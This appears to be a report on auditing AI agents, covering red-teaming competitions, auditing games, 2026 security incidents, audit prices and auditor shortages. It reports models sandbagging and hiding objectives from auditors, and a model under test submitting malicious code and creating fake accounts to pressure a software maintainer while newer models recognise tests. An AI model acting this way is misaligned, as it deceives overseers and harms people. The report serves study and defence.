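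Less skilled auditors can use some of this expertise, because the organisers kept 2,679 successful attacks and offer to test models against them on request. Such a collection goes out of date, though. When the researchers reran it, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may be safer, or it may only be better at resisting old attacks, and rerunning the same collection can't show which. For this reason, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing.

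### Who finds a planted fault

A competition shows how many attacks succeeded but not how many faults everyone missed. Researchers can measure what auditors miss by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to audit it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and did not find it.

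Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it performs worse in a test than it could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. A second team of three or four specialists, who had prepared their methods in advance, then had 160 person-hours to decide which models sandbagged.

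The specialists judged one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the faulty models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which raised their score to two out of five. Training on a single correct example was enough to bring out the faulty models' full ability. But it sometimes improved the sound models too, so the specialists still had trouble telling them apart.

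The exercise had only one team and a few models, so it can't provide a reliable error rate. The people who prepared the models were also trying to deceive the auditors, and the retailer's supplier presumably isn't. The result matters most for audits of frontier developers, where an auditor may have to judge whether a model is hiding something. It suggests that even skilled auditors need deep access, and that even with it they can miss a model that is hiding something or suspect one that isn't.

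### Few tested methods to learn from

Auditors who want to learn this work will find many proposals and few proven methods. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, as an audit of an agent must, and found 58. About two-thirds proposed an approach or a concept instead of applying an existing method. Most had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

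The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess. Some researchers measured only the model and presented the result as an audit of the whole system. For the refund agent, that would mean testing the language model without checking whether the payment tool enforces the $100 limit.

Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, so their review predates AIUC-1 and leaves out much of what commercial auditors do. It is better evidence about the research auditors can learn from than about the audits companies buy.

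Kim and colleagues went further than most by trying their assurance method on two real systems. One tags business documents at a large company, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. Assessors interview everyone from managers to users, score the answers and records against a table of good practice, and recommend improvements. Six experienced practitioners also reviewed the method. The early results were positive, and the assessments found problems specific to each system. But because the researchers ran the trials themselves, the results don't show whether an ordinary auditor would find the same problems. The researchers also didn't plant any faults, so the trials can't show how many problems they missed.

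### Three incidents in 2026

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they offered another engineer a job at a fake company and got him to download a coding test containing malware. On October 20 they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes.

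An auditor would have had to ask what the AI tool could reach from one engineer's computer and why that included the wallet developers' systems. The auditor would also have had to check whether stolen credentials were enough to run a new script on the service that approves payments, or whether a second person or a spending limit would have blocked this. Ordinary IT auditing covers all of this. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal similarly says that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

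The harder problem may have been scope, because companies mostly seek certificates such as AIUC-1 for products they sell, and an internal tool could easily go unaudited. It is also unclear how the attackers used the tool. A review of permissions could have revealed the danger if they simply gave the tool orders from the engineer's account, but if they had to trick it, Binance would have needed someone who could attack an agent to find the danger.

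The second incident was an attack by AI agents from the security start-up Cathedral, which announced in October 2026 that they had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside researchers. Cathedral says it followed research standards.

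IT auditors already know how to list each supplier's software, see which data it can open and remove access it doesn't need. Conventional penetration testers already know how to try to get from one system to the next. But attackers with AI agents can try many more routes in a day than a person can, so a tester who works entirely by hand may run out of time before finding one that works. Auditors of business systems will probably have to learn to use AI agents, even when their client has none.

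Ordinary IT auditing covers much less of the third incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that no harm resulted.

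An IT auditor could have checked whether the test system had internet access, who was watching it and how quickly they could stop it. The institute employs some of the world's most experienced AI testers, so the incident shows that even expert testers need these ordinary checks.

But an IT auditor could not have predicted what the model would do. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked just as often after the testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so an auditor who relied on questions and written policies would have been reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. So a skilled tester has to work out whether a newer model is safer or only behaves well because it recognises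 the test.

### Passing a bad agent and failing a good one

An auditor can give a false pass, approving an agent with a serious fault, or a false fail, rejecting a sound one. The Canadian company Coinkite had something close to a false pass when it used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), the tools missed a flaw in how two or more components interacted, and thieves stole more than $100 million. Each component may look fine by itself in such a case, so the whole-system audits that Davis and colleagues looked for are important.

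False fails get less attention, but they delay useful products, make companies pay for unnecessary repairs, and give vendors an excuse to look for a more lenient auditor. An attack that works on the complete system is hard to dispute, so a false fail is more likely when the auditor has to interpret strange behaviour, as Taylor's specialists did. A false fail can also happen when an auditor tests the model without the controls around it. Someone might persuade the refund agent to request a $5,000 refund, but the retailer would lose nothing if the payment system refused it.

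Suppose 1,000 agents apply for a certificate and 200 have a serious fault. A weak auditor catches 20% of the faulty agents, a skilled one catches 80%, and each wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. At these invented rates, about 17% of the agents certified by the weak auditor would be faulty, only slightly less than the 20% among all applicants. The skilled auditor would reduce that share to 5%.

| | Weak auditor | Skilled auditor |
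|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents that pass | 160 | 40 |
| Sound agents that fail | 40 | 40 |
| Certificates issued | 920 | 800 |
| Certified agents with a serious fault | 17% | 5% |

Without any audit, 20% of the agents would be faulty. The weak auditor reduces this to 17%, but its certificate looks the same as the skilled auditor's.

A certificate from a weak audit can leave buyers worse off if it leads them to relax their own precautions. Suppose the retailer would normally limit its agent to $2,000 in refunds a day, and a thief who finds a serious fault takes the whole amount. If the retailer raises the limit above $2,300 after a weak audit, its expected loss is higher than it was with no audit and the $2,000 limit. After a skilled audit, it could raise the limit to $8,000 before its expected loss exceeded that level. The retailer might also stop checking samples of refunds or ignore a customer's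 warning because the agent has a certificate.

How much buyers relax is uncertain, and a large company with its own security team may not relax at all. But the companies that received Delve's allegedly copied reports apparently raised few objections. Small businesses are the most likely to trust a certificate without reading the report, because they rarely employ anyone who could judge it.

### What a basic audit still catches

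A basic audit is still useful, because many faults are common and easy to find. In a practice round before the main exercise, Taylor's specialists had simpler models and only 40 person-hours. They mostly succeeded by prompting the models and reading their answers, though they missed one of the two faulty models. In the 2026 comparison, known attacks succeeded against the defended agents more than a fifth of the time, so an auditor with a standard test set would have found plenty for those agents' developers to fix.

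Fixing a general weakness can also help against skilled attackers. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid workers kept refining their attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and succeeded in 36% of the tasks. After the researchers retrained the model to put trusted instructions ahead of others, the workers succeeded in 12%, even though they made more attempts at each task. A vendor that blocks only the exact attacks in an auditor's test set would gain much less protection against such attackers.

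A basic audit is most useful when it checks limits that hold no matter how clever the attack is. The $100 limit alone would let a thief collect $100 over and over, so an ordinary IT auditor should confirm that the payment system also stops all refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day. The auditor can also check that the agent can open only the account of the customer writing to it. Someone could still trick the agent, but these limits keep the damage to an amount the retailer can afford.

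The auditor should then describe the result accurately. A basic audit can support the claim that the payment system enforces the refund limits, but not the claim that the agent resists prompt injection. If the auditor ran attacks, the report should state how many were new and whether the tester could adapt them to the agent, so that a buyer can quickly see whether anyone seriously tried to break it.

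Some agents can't do their job within such tight limits. An assistant that reads a manager's email and replies to strangers needs access to private information and a way to send it out. A coding agent may need to run unfamiliar programs. The safety of these agents depends largely on how the model behaves under attack, so the few people who can test that should test these agents first.

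## What audits cost and how many auditors agents would need

The supply of skilled testers depends partly on what companies will pay for them. Few auditors publish their prices, so most of the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest. The compliance software vendors Probo (2025) and ISMS.online give price ranges, as does Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification*. The consultancy Elevate Consult reports prices that it attributes to Schellman. Aona AI and TrustedSec, which sell security testing, publish prices for red teaming. Mallette is a Canadian accounting firm, so the prices in its *How Much Does a SOC 2 Audit Cost?* (2026) may be in Canadian dollars.

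AIUC-1 has no list price, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from another testing vendor. The cost depends on the size of the deployment, the choice of auditor and how many faults the company has to fix.

| Service | What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accountant's opinion on controls over several months | $5,000 for a start-up, up to about $40,000 from a large audit brand | Probo (vendor) |
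| SOC 2, either type | The same, or an opinion for a single date | $10,000 to over $100,000 | Mallette (audit firm) |
| ISO/IEC 42001, first certificate | An audit of how the company manages AI | $7,000–$20,000 | Vanta (vendor) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 from Schellman | The same | $20,000–$40,000 | Elevate Consult (second-hand) |
| ISO/IEC 42001, UK firm with 250+ staff | Everything from gap analysis to certificate, 10–20 days | £30,000 to over £50,000 | ISMS.online (vendor) |
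| AI red teaming, one round | Two to four weeks of attacks | AU$15,000–80,000 (about US$10,000–55,000) | Aona AI (vendor) |
| Continuous AI red teaming | Automated attacks with some human testing | AU$3,000–15,000 a month | Aona AI (vendor) |
| Conventional red teaming, mid-size company | A simulated attack on the company | $40,000–$80,000 | TrustedSec (vendor) |
| AIUC-1 | An audit, attack tests and quarterly retests of an agent | Not published | Mindgard (vendor) |

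Only AIUC-1 and AI red teaming would test whether a customer's message can trick the online retailer's refund agent. The nearest substitute for AIUC-1 is an ISO/IEC 42001 audit plus one round of AI red teaming, which together cost about $17,000 to $95,000 before any retests. AIUC may charge more or less than that.

The auditor's fee is often the smaller part of the total cost. Probo estimates that a start-up spends about $15,000 on SOC 2 in the first year: $5,000 on the audit, $4,000 on software and $6,000 on the people who write policies and collect evidence.

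### Why prices vary so much

Certification bodies mostly charge by the day. Vanta says their prices depend on the number of audit days, the assessors' rates, travel and overheads. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the retailer with 20 people working on AI would need 4.5 to 9.5 auditor days, so Vanta's price range works out to about $1,600 to $2,100 a day. Bulletproof's *Red Teaming G-Cloud Price List* (2024) lists conventional red teaming for British public bodies at a similar £1,400 a day (about $1,850, or $230 an hour).

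At $230 an hour, a $5,000 SOC 2 audit pays for about 22 hours. Evidence-collection software and lower wages abroad let auditors do more for the same money, but 22 hours is still very little time to sample several months of records and write a report. Because clients choose their auditors, competition can reduce the hours auditors spend as well as the price. *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (Kelly, 2026), published in the internal auditors' magazine in June, warns boards about "SOC audit mills" that offer cheap, easy assurance.

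But scarcity pushes audit prices up. ISMS.online says demand for ISO/IEC 42001 audits often exceeds supply, and expects fees to fall as more certification bodies gain accreditation. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only four bodies had that accreditation from the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand in September 2026. The number of attack testers is even harder to increase.

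Retests also cost more for agents than for most software. If the first audit takes 200 hours and each of four retests takes 40, the retailer pays for 360 hours a year, 44% of them for retests. At $230 an hour, the total is about $83,000, which would lead many small vendors to look for something cheaper.

### How many companies run agents

Survey estimates of agent use vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Even companies that are scaling agents may use them in only a few departments. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents in the same survey were scaling agents in IT, the highest share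 for any department, and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest.

Other surveys have much higher headline figures. KPMG found that 62% of large enterprises were deploying agents (Blake, 2026, *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*). In a survey by the outsourcing company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*). A company can truthfully say it has agents in production if one team uses one agent. At the low end, Digital Applied (2026) cites a survey of chief information officers by the research firm Gartner in which 17% had deployed agents.

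Many agents never get past the pilot stage. *AI Agent Statistics* (Sellers, 2026) cites another survey in which 71% of people said fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production. A pilot that handles invented customers and no money rarely needs an outside audit, and an agent that its owner drops after two months won't reach its first retest. For large companies, the 20% to 40% who use agents widely are therefore a better guide to audit demand than the 62% or 79%.

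### Counting products instead of installations

If a vendor sells the same refund agent to 3,000 retailers, one good audit can cover the model, tools and standard defences they all share. AIUC-1 already works this way, and the certified products KPMG lists, such as Fin and Cursor, have many customers. Counting each installation as a separate audit would therefore count the same work thousands of times.

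Counting products leaves out the work of checking the refund limits each retailer sets and the payment system it connects. At eight hours per retailer, checking 3,000 retailers would take 24,000 hours, far more than auditing the product itself. But a retailer's own staff or existing auditors can usually do this work because it is ordinary IT work, so it adds little to the demand for specialists.

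An agent that a company builds for itself counts as a separate product, since nobody else shares the audit. Such agents may soon become much more common. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. If companies do the same with agents, hundreds of different agents could replace one vendor's product.

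Nobody has a reliable count of agent products. AIUseCaseHub's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) lists 3,980 publicly documented deployments of AI in companies, which suggests a cautious estimate of about 4,000. Some of those systems are not agents, but companies never announce many of the agents they use. A high estimate is 40,000, which assumes that 10,000 companies have revenue above $1 billion, 40% of them are scaling agents, and each of those has ten agents that an outsider wants checked.

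### How many auditors that would take

The calculation is simple:

auditors needed = products × hours per product per year ÷ working hours per auditor

Auditing 10,000 products a year at 360 hours each would take 3.6 million hours. An auditor might spend 1,400 hours a year on audits and the rest of their working time on training, sales and administration. At that rate, the market would need about 2,570 auditors.

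The auditors don't all need the same skills. If attacking the agent takes 80 hours of the first audit and 30 hours of each retest, the work requires about 1,430 attack testers and 1,140 ordinary IT auditors. The IT auditors should be fairly easy to find among the many people with ISACA's CISA certificate, but the testers will be hard to find.

Actual demand is still tiny by comparison. If 40 agents have an AIUC-1 certificate, their audits and retests would need only about ten full-time people. But a shortage could appear suddenly if large customers, insurers or governments began to require audits.

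The 360-hour estimate could be much too high or much too low. At the low end, ISO/IEC 42006's shortest audits take 3.5 days, and the tester's half of a short pairing in Singapore took about 25 hours. Together these come to roughly 50 hours, and four ten-hour retests would bring the total to about 90 hours a year. At the high end, a large company's management audit can take 17.5 days, and two testers working for four weeks, the top of Aona AI's range, would add 320 hours. Four 80-hour retests would bring that total to 780 hours a year.

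### How long supply would take to catch up

The number needed will keep rising while new auditors train. If supply and demand each grow at a steady rate, the time until they meet is:

t = ln(need ÷ supply) ÷ ln((1 + supply growth) ÷ (1 + demand growth))

Suppose there are 500 qualified auditors and the market needs 2,570. If supply doubles every year while demand grows by 50%, supply catches up in about 5.7 years. By then the market would need nearly 26,000 auditors, about ten times the initial demand. If demand grows as fast as supply, supply never catches up.

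None of these inputs is well known, but there is some evidence for each:

- **Auditors today.** The 16 testing firms in Singapore's pilot would have about 200 testers if each employed a dozen. Britain's roughly 80 specialist AI assurance firms would have about 1,900 staff if they were of average size for that industry, though many of those people don't test agents. A range of 200 to 2,000 is a guess based on these figures.
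- **Demand growth.** Weighting McKinsey's figures by company size implies that the share of companies scaling agents rose by about 20% in a year. Blake cites a Deloitte forecast of spending on autonomous business systems that implies growth of 42% to 52% a year until 2030.
- **Supply growth.** India's list of approved security audit firms recently grew at a rate of about 30% a year, and the number of CMMC assessors at about 130%.

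Changing one input at a time and leaving the others as in the first example gives these results:

| Input | Range | Auditors needed now | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 4,000 to 40,000 | 1,030 to 10,290 | 2.5 to 10.5 |
| Hours per product per year | 90 to 780 | 640 to 5,570 | 0.9 to 8.4 |
| Working hours per auditor | 1,600 to 1,200 | 2,250 to 3,000 | 5.2 to 6.2 |
| Auditors today | 2,000 to 200 | 2,570 | 0.9 to 8.9 |
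| Demand growth per year | 20% to 52% | 2,570 | 3.2 to 6.0 |
| Supply growth per year | 130% to 30% | 2,570 | 3.8 to never |

The number of auditors needed now depends most on the number of products, closely followed by the hours spent on each. Estimates range from about 225 auditors, using all the low figures, to 26,000, using all the high ones, so any single number for the shortage mostly reflects the assumptions behind it.

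The catch-up time depends most on how fast the supply of auditors grows, because that determines whether supply ever meets demand. If supply grew by 70% a year instead of 100%, catching up would take 13 years instead of 5.7. Doubling every year would also be hard, because each qualified auditor would have to train one new auditor a year, and nobody could leave for a better-paid job at a bank or an AI company. The number of CMMC assessors grew faster than that for eight months, but many of them were already experienced security staff who needed a certificate, and there is no similar reserve of people who know how to attack agents.

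The formula assumes that demand keeps growing by 50% a year, which probably overstates the delay, since growth will slow once most companies that want agents have them. But a new law could suddenly multiply demand, which a steady growth rate doesn't capture.

### Can AI do the audits?

The best hope for easing the shortage is that AI will cut the hours an audit takes. It can already speed up much of the work, such as matching refunds against payment records, comparing an agent's permissions with its job, rerunning old attacks and drafting the report. Fieldguide (2026) sells agents that help accounting firms with audits, and the AICPA has published a practice aid that covers firms' own use of AI in audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

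AI has already cut the price of some security testing. Veiseh (2025), in *How Much Does a Penetration Test Cost in 2026?*, puts most conventional penetration tests at $10,000 to $30,000 and AI testing subscriptions at $499 a month and up. Veiseh runs a company that sells AI testing, so the comparison is partly an advertisement. Coverage may matter more than price. Synack, another vendor, says in *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* that most organisations test only about 32% of the places an attacker could try in each engagement. An AI tester that runs all night could cover many more of them. Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems suggests that AI can also do some of the difficult work.

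Automated tests also cost money. The software company Netguru ran automated attacks on a working agent and found that each one triggered the agent's full workload (*AI Security Testing Costs Overview*). Testing the refund agent 5,000 times means running the model and its tools 5,000 times, preferably in a copy that can't pay out real money.

There is less evidence that AI can replace skilled testers. In experiments by CAISI and by Nasr and colleagues, skilled people did far better than standard, fixed attacks. Newer AI attackers may do much better than those attacks did. Mindgard sells an automated testing platform but still recommends human red teamers for attacks that manipulate an agent through a series of steps.

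Companies also seem less willing to rely on automated checks alone. Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, 56% in August already let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). A drop that large in a month may partly reflect different respondents. The survey question was about software changes rather than audits, but both depend on whether an automated test can be trusted without a person checking it.

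AI's effect on the auditor shortage depends on whether it keeps reducing the hours needed per product. If AI halved those hours once, the market would need about 1,290 auditors, and supply would catch up 2.4 years sooner. If the hours fell by 20% every year, 50% growth in products would mean only 20% more work, and supply would catch up in 3.2 years. If AI halved the hours every year, total work would shrink even as the number of agents grew, and supply would catch up in under two years, faster than any training scheme could achieve.

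Those savings are real only if the automated audits find the same faults. Fieldguide's AIUC-1 certificate is useful evidence about whether its agents protect clients' records, but a buyer also needs to know how often the agents miss a failed control.

Testing a tool on planted faults could show how often it misses them. If it finds all 30 faults in a test, its miss rate could still be up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to find about 300 out of 300. That is a lot of work for one audit firm, but an accreditation body could run the test once on behalf of all the firms that use the tool. It would have to repeat the test, with new faults, whenever the tool's model changed.

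A popular tool could also cause hundreds of audits to miss the same flaws, so auditors should redo a sample of its work by hand and run some attacks with a different vendor's model. Both checks need skilled testers, so they use up part of the time that automation saves.
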